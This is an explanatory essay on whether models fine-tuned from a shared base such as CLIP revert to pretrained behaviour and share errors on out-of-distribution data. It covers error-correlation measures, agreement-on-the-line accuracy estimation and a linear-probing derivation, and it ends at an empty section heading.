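# Do lightly fine-tuned models fall back on shared pretrained behaviour on out-of-distribution data?

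## The question and the three claims inside it

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data and training it a little further on a narrower task. The first stage, called pretraining, produces the base model. Pretraining is far more expensive than fine-tuning and few organisations can afford it, so many developers fine-tune the same handful of base models for their own purposes. All the models that descend from one base began with the same weights, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, and a short round of fine-tuning may leave those weights close to where they were. The question is whether these models therefore fall back on what the base model would have done when they meet inputs unlike their fine-tuning data, in which case they might all make the same mistakes.

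### From base model to fine-tuned model

Pretraining often needs no hand-labelled examples. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation models" for such base models, describes how the training task can come from the data itself. BERT, an early language model, learned by guessing missing words from the words around them.

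OpenAI trained CLIP, an image model, to match pictures to text, using 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's features, and its text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training moves each picture's list closer to the list for its own caption and further from the lists for the other captions in the batch.

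A developer might want to sort small photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR10 (airplanes, cats, ships and so on), a standard dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images (*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, 2025). *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) used this setup with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, as the base model. The developer adds a head, a last layer that turns the features B(x) of an image x into a prediction. The head has a list of weights vₖ for each class k, computes the weighted sum vₖ·B(x), and picks the class with the highest sum.

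Linear probing, which freezes the image encoder and trains only the head, is the way to train this system that takes the least compute. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the encoder and the head, usually with a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and for a few epochs (passes through the training data). *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains that full fine-tuning can adapt the encoder's features to the task, which linear probing cannot do.

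Large language models are awkward to fine-tune in full, because every new task produces another complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a way round this. Their method freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B (a matrix now, not the encoder) is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the rank r is the narrow dimension they share. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, which has about 151 million entries, B and A together have fewer than 50,000 entries at rank 2. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even at that size. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model.

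The rank limits the form of the correction, but a low-rank correction can still be large. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) treats α as the setting users adjust to control its magnitude. Saxena and colleagues count LoRA as a form of full fine-tuning because it also changes the features, and they report similar trends for both. "Light fine-tuning" covers linear probing and any run of a few epochs at a small learning rate.

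### What makes an input unfamiliar

Data drawn in the same way as the fine-tuning data is in-distribution (ID). Data that comes from a different source or has been altered is out-of-distribution (OOD). For the CIFAR10 classifier, the standard OOD test is CIFAR10-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it alongside a counterpart built from ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that damage ordinary test images in 15 ways, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They asked researchers not to train on the damaged images, so the developer fine-tunes on clean photographs of ships and then tests the classifier on ships in fog.

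Corruptions like these are a synthetic shift. Radford and colleagues were more interested in natural shifts, where the new images come from a different source, such as a set of sketches of the same objects. They note from earlier work that techniques that help with synthetic corruption often fail to help consistently with natural shifts, so a finding on CIFAR10-C may not carry over to a new hospital's scans.

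Out-of-distribution (OOD) here means unlike the fine-tuning data. Foggy and blurred photographs are common on the internet, and CLIP's pretraining data very probably included many of them. An image can therefore be OOD for the head even if the encoder was pretrained on many similar images, so falling back on the base model isn't bad in itself and could even give a better answer.

### The worry, in its newer and older forms

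Saxena and colleagues came to the question because they wanted to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled OOD data by checking how often several models give the same prediction. The method requires models that agree much less on OOD data than on ID data. Earlier work had found this pattern in networks trained from scratch for hundreds of epochs, and Saxena and colleagues thought it "conceivable" that the randomness of such long training moves the models' weights far apart and makes their errors differ.

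Fine-tuned models get much less training than models trained from scratch. Saxena and colleagues trained a small image network from scratch on CIFAR10 for up to 200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. When they fine-tuned language models for question answering, they stopped at 20 epochs and used a learning rate of a few millionths or less. The two kinds of run used different optimisers, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide. They suggested that models still this close to their shared starting point might "revert back" to their pretrained behaviour on OOD data and make highly correlated predictions. They offered this as an intuition to test, and their experiments supported it for some ways of varying the fine-tuning run but not for others.

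The Stanford report had raised a broader version three years earlier, which it called homogenization. Bommasani and colleagues observed that almost all the leading language-processing systems of the time were built on a few base models, and warned that every system built on a base model inherits its defects. They compared the base model to a part used in many makes of car, where one manufacturing fault affects them all. They state this inheritance firmly in their introduction but are more careful in their ethics chapter, where they ask for research on how far shared training data leads to uniform failures in adapted models and add that homogenization is not inevitable.

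This older worry applies to both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it has nothing to do with distances between weights. Saxena and colleagues added a mechanism.

### Reversion, correlation and proximity

Their intuition contains three claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

*Reversion* means that a single fine-tuned model, given an OOD input, produces the output its own starting point would have given. CLIP allows a direct test of this, because the base model can classify images without fine-tuning. Its text encoder converts a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a ship", into a list of numbers, and these lists serve as the weights of a classification head. This is called zero-shot classification, and "pretrained behaviour" here means the base model's zero-shot predictions.

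Radford and colleagues, for a different purpose, trained a new linear head on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled images. Compared with the zero-shot head, the new head was 9.2 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet, but 4.7 points less accurate on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object and 3.8 points less accurate on ObjectNet, another collection of natural photographs. If the classifier had reverted completely to zero-shot CLIP on those last two datasets, its accuracy would have matched zero-shot CLIP's, so complete reversion is false there. Partial reversion remains possible, because average accuracy doesn't show how often the two heads gave the same answer.

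The starting point is less clear for many fine-tuned models. If the developer initialises the new head randomly, the model's first predictions are arbitrary, so there is no sensible pretrained answer to fall back on. Two developers who do this with the same base model start with the same encoder but different heads, so their models' first predictions differ.

The *correlation* claim is that two models fine-tuned from the same base tend to be wrong on the same inputs more often than expected from their separate error rates. It does not imply anything about what the base model itself would have answered.

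*Proximity* is the causal claim that the models err together because their weights are close. This must be true at the limit, since two networks of the same design with identical weights compute the same function. Radford and colleagues came close to this limit when they trained heads on a few examples per class with a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot weights. The tuning procedure often chose a penalty so strong that the result was just the zero-shot classifier. It is unclear how far the effect extends beyond the limit. The effect is also hard to isolate, because models from one base share its architecture, its pretraining data and whatever its features leave out, each of which would also be expected to correlate their errors.

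The first two claims are logically linked. If two models both revert completely to a common starting point, they give the same output on every OOD input, and each is wrong exactly where the starting point was wrong. The link weakens quickly when reversion is partial. If each model reverts on 80% of the OOD images, both revert on at least 60% of them, and they agree on those. If each reverts on half, there may be no image on which both revert. The starting point must also be shared, because two models that revert completely to different random heads may disagree a great deal.

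Models can also make the same errors without reverting to pretrained behaviour, for example when their fine-tuning data teaches them the same mistake. Bommasani and colleagues cite image classifiers that used green grass as evidence of a cow. Similarly, if most of the ships in a fine-tuning set are on blue water, two models may both learn to look for blue water and miss a ship in dry dock that zero-shot CLIP might have recognised. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) studied how often separate systems fail the same individuals. In experiments separate from those on shared base models, it found that sharing training data appears to make this overlap worse.

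Unrelated models can also fail on the same inputs because those inputs are hard. Suppose half the corrupted images are mild and each of two models gets 10% of them wrong, while the other half are severe and each model gets 50% wrong. Suppose also that the models have nothing in common, so their errors are independent within each half. Each model is wrong on 30% of all images, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on 9% of images. They are both wrong on 13%, because both make more errors on the severe half.

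Linear probes suggest an intermediate case. If the frozen encoder gives a foggy ship and a foggy airplane nearly the same features, almost every probe on that encoder will confuse the two. The shared error then comes from the base model, even if none of the probes reproduces the base model's own answers.

A developer's best response depends on these distinctions. If fine-tuned models revert to pretrained behaviour, testing the base model on out-of-distribution inputs will show in advance where they fail. If they share errors because their weights are close, longer training or larger update steps might make their errors less alike. If the fine-tuning data is the cause, longer training, larger steps or a different base model won't help much.

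### Who needs the answer

The answer matters to anyone who combines several models. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 20% of foggy images. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on about 10% of images, so a majority vote roughly halves the error rate. If they all fail on the same images, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time and takes three times the compute.

The same applies when a second model checks the first. If each is wrong on 20% of images, both are wrong on 4% when their errors are independent, but on 20% when their errors are identical, in which case the check catches nothing. Bommasani and colleagues warned about this sort of arrangement, where using one base model in several critical systems could make the systems and their failsafes fail together. A system and its safeguard can share a base model even if they come from different suppliers.

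Some people also treat disagreement between models as a warning sign. Labels for OOD data are expensive, and comparing two models' predictions doesn't require them. Saxena and colleagues built their accuracy estimates on such comparisons, but they advise deployers not to make agreement their only signal. If the models make the same errors on OOD data, accuracy can collapse while their predictions still match, and people watching for disagreement will wrongly conclude that the models are working.

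## Measuring whether two models fail together

The joint failure rate of two models is the share of inputs that both get wrong. It is hard to interpret without each model's own error rate. If two models are each wrong on 20% of inputs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%. If each is wrong on only 5%, a joint failure rate of 4% means that they share most of their errors. Researchers adjust for the error rates in several ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same pair.

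### Four measures

Write J for the joint failure rate and e₁ and e₂ for the two models' separate error rates.

*Agreement* is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same prediction, whether right or wrong. It is the only one of the four measures that needs no labels. It adds together the inputs both models get right and the inputs on which both give the same wrong answer:

agreement = (1 − e₁ − e₂ + J) + sJ

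The bracketed term is the share of examples that both models get right, and s is the fraction of joint failures in which the two wrong answers match. With two classes, each example has only one wrong answer, so s is always 1.

*Error correlation* is the ordinary Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables, "the first model is wrong" and "the second model is wrong":

error correlation = (J − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

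The measure is 0 when the two models' errors are independent and 1 when the models are wrong on exactly the same inputs. If they give different wrong answers to the same question, that still counts as a shared error.

The *homogenization ratio* comes from *Picking on the Same Person* and divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected from the separate error rates:

homogenization ratio = J / (e₁e₂)

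An example in the paper has four people and two systems. If both systems fail the same two people, the joint failure rate J is 0.5, the expected rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the ratio is 2. If one system fails two people and the second fails the other two, the ratio is 0. A ratio of 1 means joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems' errors were independent. The definition extends to any number of systems, and the systems can be doing different tasks because it uses only whether each one succeeds or fails.

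*Agreement when both are wrong* is the fraction s on its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. Unlike measures based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, it distinguishes two models making the same mistake from two models making different ones. Models that pick wrong answers at random will sometimes match, so the measure needs a baseline. For questions with four options, three of them wrong, the baseline is one in three. Average agreement was 0.6 on the leaderboard with four-option questions, and 0.423 on another where most questions had ten options and the baseline was 0.127.

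This last measure does not capture how often the two models fail together. A pair might give the same wrong answer in nearly all its joint failures, even if it has very few.

### How accuracy gets into the numbers

The rate at which two models agree and the rate at which both fail can each rank pairs of models largely by accuracy. Two models that are each 99% accurate agree on at least 98% of inputs, however differently they handle the hard ones. Inaccurate models often fail on the same inputs even if their errors are independent.

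Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, checked how large this effect is in practice. (This is a different Kim from the first author of *Correlated Errors*.) Kim tested 30 language models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, and computed five measures of diversity for every possible group of two, three or four models, 31,900 groups in all. Kim then examined whether these measures predict how much a majority vote improves on the group's best member, after controlling for the members' accuracy.

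Three of the measures are averaged over the pairs in a group. "Strict diversity" is the share of questions that at least one of the pair gets wrong, "disagreement" is the share that exactly one gets right, and "double-fault" is J. Two models that give different wrong answers don't count as disagreeing. The fourth measure, Jaccard overlap, divides J by the share of questions that at least one model gets wrong. The fifth, focal diversity, is based on how many other members fail on the questions where a given member fails.

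For groups of three models, the best member's accuracy and the average accuracy together accounted for 98.9% of the variation in their strict diversity rankings. The figure was 92.2% for disagreement, 85.7% for double-fault, 56.4% for Jaccard overlap and 45.2% for focal diversity. A developer who picked a varied group of models by strict diversity would in effect be picking inaccurate ones.

Some of this is unavoidable arithmetic. For any pair,

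average error rate = J + ½ × disagreement

so once the average error rate is fixed, disagreement and J contain the same information. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of inputs and jointly wrong on 18% must disagree, in Kim's sense, on exactly 24%.

Ignoring accuracy can reverse a conclusion. In the raw data, groups of three models with more overlap in their errors seemed to benefit more from voting, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between Jaccard overlap and the gain over the best member. After Kim controlled for best and average accuracy, the correlation was −0.23. Double-fault was the only measure whose correlation with the gain kept its sign under every control, at −0.45 before the accuracy adjustment and −0.43 after it. Shared errors therefore seem to reduce what a vote can add, though the effect ranged from about −0.18 to −0.57 depending on the models and questions, and was weakest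 on hard questions. Kim dropped 144 of the 500 sampled questions because at least one model's answer could not be parsed, and those questions were harder than average.

Error correlation and the homogenization ratio were not among the five measures. Both are meant to correct for the models' accuracy by comparing J with e₁e₂, but accuracy still limits the values they can take.

The highest possible ratio falls as the error rate rises. If two identical models each have error rate e, J is also e and the ratio is 1/e. The ratio is therefore 20 when the models are wrong on 5% of inputs but only 3.3 when they are wrong on 30%, although they share every error in both cases. *Picking on the Same Person* tested whether its measure tracked accuracy, and a linear fit explained at most 6% of the measure's variation. However, the test used versions of the ratio computed over groups of people, such as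 people with the same hair colour. These group averages were mostly lower than the ratio for individuals, so the limit was less likely to affect them. The problem is especially serious for OOD comparisons because accuracy usually falls on OOD data, which lowers the highest possible ratio.

Error correlation has a different limit, which depends on how far apart the two models' accuracies are. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 60%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.41, even if the weaker model fails on every input that the stronger one fails on. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) divides the correlation by the largest value that the two accuracies allow, which changes nothing when the accuracies are equal. It then tests how well this adjusted correlation predicts how much a weaker language model's vote helps a stronger one. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions,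 the adjusted correlation explained 67% of the variation in the benefit, while the raw correlation explained no more than 9% on any of the three test sets. Part of that success follows from the definition, because the adjusted correlation and the two accuracies together determine how many questions the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong.

Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong avoids the most obvious problem, because it ignores every question that either model gets right. But the questions that remain depend on how accurate the models are. Two strong models fail together mainly on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, while two weak models also fail together on many ordinary questions. This alone should make the strong models' wrong answers match more often. Kim and colleagues did find that wrong answers matched more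 often among more accurate models, but this measure can't show how much of the increase comes from the questions.

Even a perfect correction for average accuracy would not account for some inputs being harder than others. In the earlier example, two unrelated models failed together on 13% of images only because both did worse on severe corruption, yet they have a homogenization ratio of 1.4 and an error correlation of 0.19. A ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence that two models share errors because they share a base. A much better test is to compare them with models from different bases that are about as accurate on the same inputs.

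### Accuracy and agreement on one line

Agreement is still used despite these problems because it needs no labels. Its use for predicting OOD accuracy relies on a pattern that *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documented across more than 3,000 trained models. The paper plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, so a model's ID accuracy was enough to predict its OOD accuracy.

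The line is straightest after a transformation of both axes. Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 1, so a linear trend in raw accuracy can only hold over a limited range. Miller and colleagues applied the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a fraction p of the curve's area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. The transform stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Accuracy-on-the-line is then the relation

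Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept

with one slope and one intercept for all the models tested on that pair of datasets.

For CIFAR10 classifiers tested on foggy images, the line accounted for 99% of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and when Miller and colleagues varied the length of training or the amount of data, the models moved along the line. But on Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital not in their training data, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Some pretrained models also follow a different line from models trained from scratch.

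Fitting this line requires labelled OOD data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates it without those labels, by plotting OOD agreement against ID agreement for pairs of neural networks, again after the probit transform. Wherever accuracy fell on a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. For CIFAR10 and foggy images, the slope was 0.834 for accuracy and 0.870 for agreement, and the intercepts were −0.228 and −0.239. Of the six datasets in the main results where both linear fits were strong, only one showed a statistically significant difference in slope. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line.

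There was no obvious reason to expect this, because accuracy compares a model with the truth, while agreement compares it with another model that may be wrong. Baek and colleagues also tested random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods that aren't neural networks. Agreement often followed a line for these too, but its slope and intercept didn't match those for accuracy. They didn't fully explain why neural networks are different.

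### Estimating accuracy without OOD labels

If the two lines coincide, the agreement line can stand in for the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues turned this into a procedure called ALine-S, which needs several models, a labelled ID set and an unlabelled OOD set:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on the ID set.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the ID set and on the OOD set.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a straight line to them, which gives a slope and an intercept.
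4. Put each model's transformed ID accuracy into that line and reverse the transform to get an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

With the fitted values for fog, a model that is 95% accurate on clean images gets an estimate of 88.3%. The accuracy line, which needs labels to fit, gives 87.4%.

ALine-S uses a model's agreement with the others only to fit the line. A second version, ALine-D, uses it directly. For each pair, agreement-on-the-line implies that

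average Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + slope × [average Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)]

where each average is over the two models. Everything on the right is known, so each pair supplies one equation about the unknown OOD accuracies, and three models are enough to solve for all of them.

On satellite images from later years, ALine-S's accuracy estimates were off by 1.4 percentage points on average and ALine-D's by 1.3. Treating a pair's OOD agreement as its accuracy gave an average error of 9 points. On Camelyon17, ALine-S was off by 8.3 points on average and ALine-D by 5.5. A developer can anticipate this failure without labels by checking whether the agreements fall on a line, which they don't on Camelyon17.

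ALine works only if agreement falls along with accuracy, so Saxena and colleagues require the models' errors to be "sufficiently decorrelated" (*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*). If the models are too alike, they agree about as often on OOD data as on ID data, and the agreement points lie close to the diagonal where the two are equal. ALine then predicts little or no drop in accuracy, even when the shift is damaging.

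### What the line requires of a pair

To work out how much decorrelation is sufficient, suppose two ten-class models are each 95% accurate on ID data and 70% accurate on OOD data, and agree on 94% of ID inputs. Suppose also that the slope is 1.

The intercept is the difference between the transformed accuracies, Φ⁻¹(0.70) − Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 0.524 − 1.645 = −1.121. The ID agreement of 94% transforms to 1.555, and adding the intercept gives 0.434. Under agreement-on-the-line, this pair would therefore agree on about 67% of OOD inputs.

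If their OOD errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, both models would be right on 49% of inputs and would give the same wrong answer on another 1%, for an agreement of 50%. Identical models would agree on 100%. The required 67% lies between these, but agreement alone can't determine how often the models fail together, because that also depends on how often their wrong answers match. With both error rates at 30%, the formula for agreement becomes

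0.668 = 0.4 + (1 + s)J

If half of the joint failures involve the same wrong answer, s is 0.5 and J is about 18%. That is about twice the 9% expected from independent errors, and the error correlation is 0.42. Other values of s give other answers:

| OOD behaviour of the two models | Agreement | Joint failure | Homogenization ratio | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 50% | 9% | 1.0 | 0 |
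| On the line, wrong answers always match | 67% | 13% | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| On the line, wrong answers match half the time | 67% | 18% | 2.0 | 0.42 |
| On the line, wrong answers match one time in nine | 67% | 24% | 2.7 | 0.72 |
| Identical predictions | 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 1 |

Among the pairs on the line, joint failure is highest when the wrong answers match least. If fewer of the joint failures count as agreement, the models must both be right more often to reach the same level of agreement. Since their accuracies are fixed, they must then also both be wrong more often.

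The same pair shows how the homogenization ratio can mislead. If s is also 0.5 on ID data, the models fail together on 2.7% of ID inputs, which gives a ratio of about 11 and an error correlation of 0.51. On OOD data the ratio is 2 and the correlation is 0.42. Judged by the ratio alone, the models seem far less alike on OOD data, but most of the drop comes from their higher error rates.

ALine misestimates OOD accuracy for pairs of models that are off the line. If the two models kept their 94% agreement on OOD data, the pair equation would put their OOD accuracy at 95%, which is 25 points too high. If their errors were instead independent on both kinds of data, they would agree on 90% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs, whereas a pair on the line would agree on 57% of the OOD inputs. ALine would then estimate their OOD accuracy at 64%, which is 6 points too low.

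So agreement-on-the-line rules out near-identical predictions when accuracy drops this much, but it gives no reason to think errors are independent, and in this example it requires them to be correlated. The same holds whenever two equally accurate models agree exactly as often as they are right. The formula for agreement then reduces to J = e/(1 + s). Since s can't exceed 1, each model must fail on at least half of the inputs that the other fails on.

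Baek and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR10, saved its weights every five epochs, and compared the saved versions with one another. These versions had the same initial weights and training data, and the paper calls them "highly correlated", but their agreement still followed a line that matched the one for accuracy. A group of fine-tuned models could therefore pass the same test and still share many errors, and finding out how many requires some labelled OOD data.

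## Why predictions far from the fine-tuning data may stay where they started

Two fine-tuned models might give the same answer to an unfamiliar input because fine-tuning never changed either model's answer. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights only in directions that affect its outputs on the fine-tuning examples, so if the output for another input depends only on other directions, it does not change. This reasoning is exact for linear probing and approximate for full fine-tuning.

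### The first-order argument

Write f(x; θ) for the score that a network with weights θ gives an input x for one class, and θ₀ for the weights before fine-tuning. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the score at x changes as that weight changes. If the weights move only a little, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Gradient descent builds the change θ − θ₀ out of the fine-tuning examples. At each step, every example xᵢ pushes the weights along its own gradient, by an amount that depends on how wrong its current score is. As long as the gradients stay close to their initial values, these pushes add up to

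θ − θ₀ ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

where βᵢ is the total push from example i. Putting this into the first formula gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where k(xᵢ, x) = ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The function k, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a step that raises the score at xᵢ also raises the score at x. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) gives the same formula for a version of CLIP whose outputs are linear in its weights. If the gradient at x is orthogonal to the gradient at every fine-tuning example, every term in the sum is zero and x keeps its starting score.

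Suppose a network has two weights and is fine-tuned on one example, whose gradient is (1, 0). If training raises that example's score by 2, the score of an input with gradient (0, 1) doesn't change, and the score of an input with gradient (0.6, 0.8) rises by 1.2.

This condition depends on gradients, and how unfamiliar an image looks to a person may be a poor guide to whether it holds. A photo of a ship in fog probably has much the same gradient as one of a ship in sunshine, and if so, its score will change along with the others. An odd image can also have an unusually large gradient in the directions that fine-tuning changed, and its score then changes more than those of ordinary images.

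### Linear probing with squared loss

In linear probing, the score is v·B(x), where v is the head and B(x) is the frozen encoder's feature vector. The score is linear in v, with gradient B(x), so the first-order formula is exact however far the head moves.

Suppose a developer trains a head to separate ships from airplanes. The target yᵢ is 1 for a ship and −1 for an airplane, and the loss is half the average of (v·B(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². It helps to describe the features in coordinates that are uncorrelated on the training images. Let λ be the variance of the features along one of these coordinates (assuming that they average zero), and let v* be the value of the head along it that fits the training data best. The gradient of the loss along that coordinate is λ(v − v*), so a gradient step of size η has the effect

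new v − v* = (1 − ηλ) × (old v − v*)

Every step multiplies the remaining error by the same factor. After T steps,

v = r × (initial v) + (1 − r) × v*, where r = (1 − ηλ)^T

The trained head is thus a weighted average of its initial value and the best-fitting value, and r is the share of the initial value that survives. With a step size of 0.1, that share depends on the variance as follows:

| Variance of the feature direction | Share of the initial value left after 100 steps | Steps needed to halve it |
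|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 693 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 6,931 |

Training relearns the direction of variance 1 almost completely and hardly touches the direction of variance 0.001. (That direction also takes on 1% of v*, which is negligible unless v* is very large.)

The developer won't notice the leftover weight on clean photographs. A typical feature value along the weak direction is √0.001, or about 0.03, so the head's weight there adds almost nothing to the score. But if fog changes the features so that a typical value is 1, the same weight adds about 32 times as much.

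Suppose the encoder has only these two directions, with variances 1 and 0.001, and the best-fitting head is (1, 0). Run A starts from a head of (0.5, 1) and run B from (−0.3, −1). After 100 steps the heads are (1.00, 0.99) and (1.00, −0.99). A clean image of a ship with features (1, 0.03) scores 1.03 in run A and 0.97 in run B, so both runs classify it as a ship. A foggy image of a ship with features (0.5, 1) scores 1.49 in run A and −0.49 in run B, so run B misclassifies it as an airplane.

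The general rule comes from subtracting one trained head from the other. If both runs use the same data, the best-fitting terms cancel and

difference between trained heads = r × (difference between initial heads)

along each direction. If the two runs also start from the same head, the difference is zero and they agree on every input, ID or OOD. Shuffling the data adds some noise to the updates, but each update is still a combination of training features, so very little of the noise falls along the weak direction. Training on different subsets of the data gives the runs different best-fitting heads, and only about 1% of that difference reaches the trained heads along the weak direction.

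### What the model falls back on

In this derivation, the model reverts to the base model's encoder combined with whatever head the developer started from. If two developers both start from CLIP's zero-shot head, their models keep zero-shot CLIP's contribution along the weak directions, including any mistakes it causes. If they start from random heads, each model keeps a different arbitrary contribution. If they both start from a head of zeros, the models have no starting contribution to keep, so they score OOD images almost entirely on the directions they relearned.

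Reversion in this sense is usually partial. In run A, the foggy ship's score gets 0.5 from the relearned direction and 0.99 from the leftover. Models that share no leftover can still make the same errors because of the relearned part. The disagreement between random heads is noise, and in the example it makes run B misclassify a ship that the relearned direction alone would have classified correctly.

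This would explain why, in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, randomly initialising the heads produced agreement-on-the-line when varying the data order or data subset did not, but it remains a conjecture. Saxena and colleagues don't give this derivation, and they state that they have no theoretical guarantees for their findings, including the importance of random initialisation. Their classifiers may also behave differently from a model trained with squared loss. With cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, the surviving share no longer follows the simple formula. However, every step still moves the head only along the features of training images, so a direction in which those features are all zero keeps its initial weight.

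### Where the argument stops working

The leftover disappears if training goes on long enough. After 100,000 steps at a step size of 0.1, less than 0.01% of the initial value remains even in the direction of variance 0.001. With batches of 100 images, that is 200 epochs on CIFAR10, much more than light fine-tuning.

Raising the step size has the same effect as training for more steps, but the strongest direction limits how far a developer can raise it. In the two-direction example, training diverges if the step size exceeds 2. Just below that limit, the weak direction still keeps 82% of its initial value after 100 steps. In full fine-tuning, a large step size can also undermine the argument by moving the weights out of the region where the gradients stay close to their initial values.

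Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, removes what remains of the head's initial weights, even in directions where the fine-tuning data provide no information. Without it, the direction of variance 0.001 keeps 37% of its initial value after 10,000 steps. With a decay strength of 0.01, it keeps almost none, and the head settles at about a tenth of the best-fitting value along that direction, wherever it started. Two runs with different random heads would then agree again, although neither has reverted to pretrained behaviour. A penalty that pulls the head towards the zero-shot weights, like the one Radford and colleagues used, strengthens reversion instead.

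The linear-probe derivation also assumes that the features stay fixed. Full fine-tuning changes them, and they may come to vary a great deal along a direction in which they hardly varied at the start. The encoder's outputs on OOD inputs can then change even though training included none of those inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe this feature distortion.

### A theorem about shared features

In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) derived exact results for a similar system, two-layer networks whose first layer has random weights and stays frozen, much like the encoder in linear probing. They fit the last layer with ridge regression, which minimises squared loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The inputs are Gaussian, with one covariance for ID data and another for OOD data, and the true labels are a linear function of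 the input plus noise. The outputs are numbers instead of classes, so the paper measures disagreement as the mean squared difference between two networks' outputs.

Two of these networks can have separate training samples, different frozen weights, or both. For each kind of pair, Lee and colleagues asked whether OOD disagreement is a linear function of ID disagreement as the width of the frozen layer varies. Their results hold in the limit where the width, the sample size and the input dimension all grow in proportion.

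The relation is exactly linear for pairs that share a sample and for pairs that share nothing, provided the layer has more units than there are training examples and the ridge penalty approaches zero. The line has the same slope as the line for prediction error, as Baek and colleagues had observed in trained networks, but the intercepts can differ. With a positive penalty, the relation is only approximately linear. For pairs that share their frozen weights, it is not linear, because their disagreement contains two terms that vary differently with width, and no single slope and intercept can fit both.

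Pairs that share frozen weights resemble linear probes trained on different subsets of the data with the same encoder, so the theorem is consistent with such probes missing the agreement line. It can't explain why randomly initialized heads help, because ridge regression solves for the last layer directly, with no initial head. When the exact result holds, the solution is the smallest head that fits the training data, which gradient descent would also reach if every head started at zero.

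As the frozen layer becomes very wide, disagreement falls to zero for pairs of models that share a training sample, but not for pairs that share frozen weights. In that limit, the predictions depend on the training data and not on which random features a network has. The missing line therefore doesn't mean that sharing features makes two models agree too much. This result may not carry over to CLIP, because a pretrained encoder is far from random, but it shows that shared features don't always matter more than shared data.

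Lee and colleagues also tested their networks on real images, using 1,000 training images and between 3,000 and 49,000 random features. Disagreement between networks trained on the same sample followed a line on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a small ImageNet, and the Camelyon17 tumour images. Prediction error showed no clear line on the last two. They attribute this to a change in how labels relate to images, which affects error but not disagreement. A straight line for disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee that error follows it.

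### Testing CLIP on other tasks

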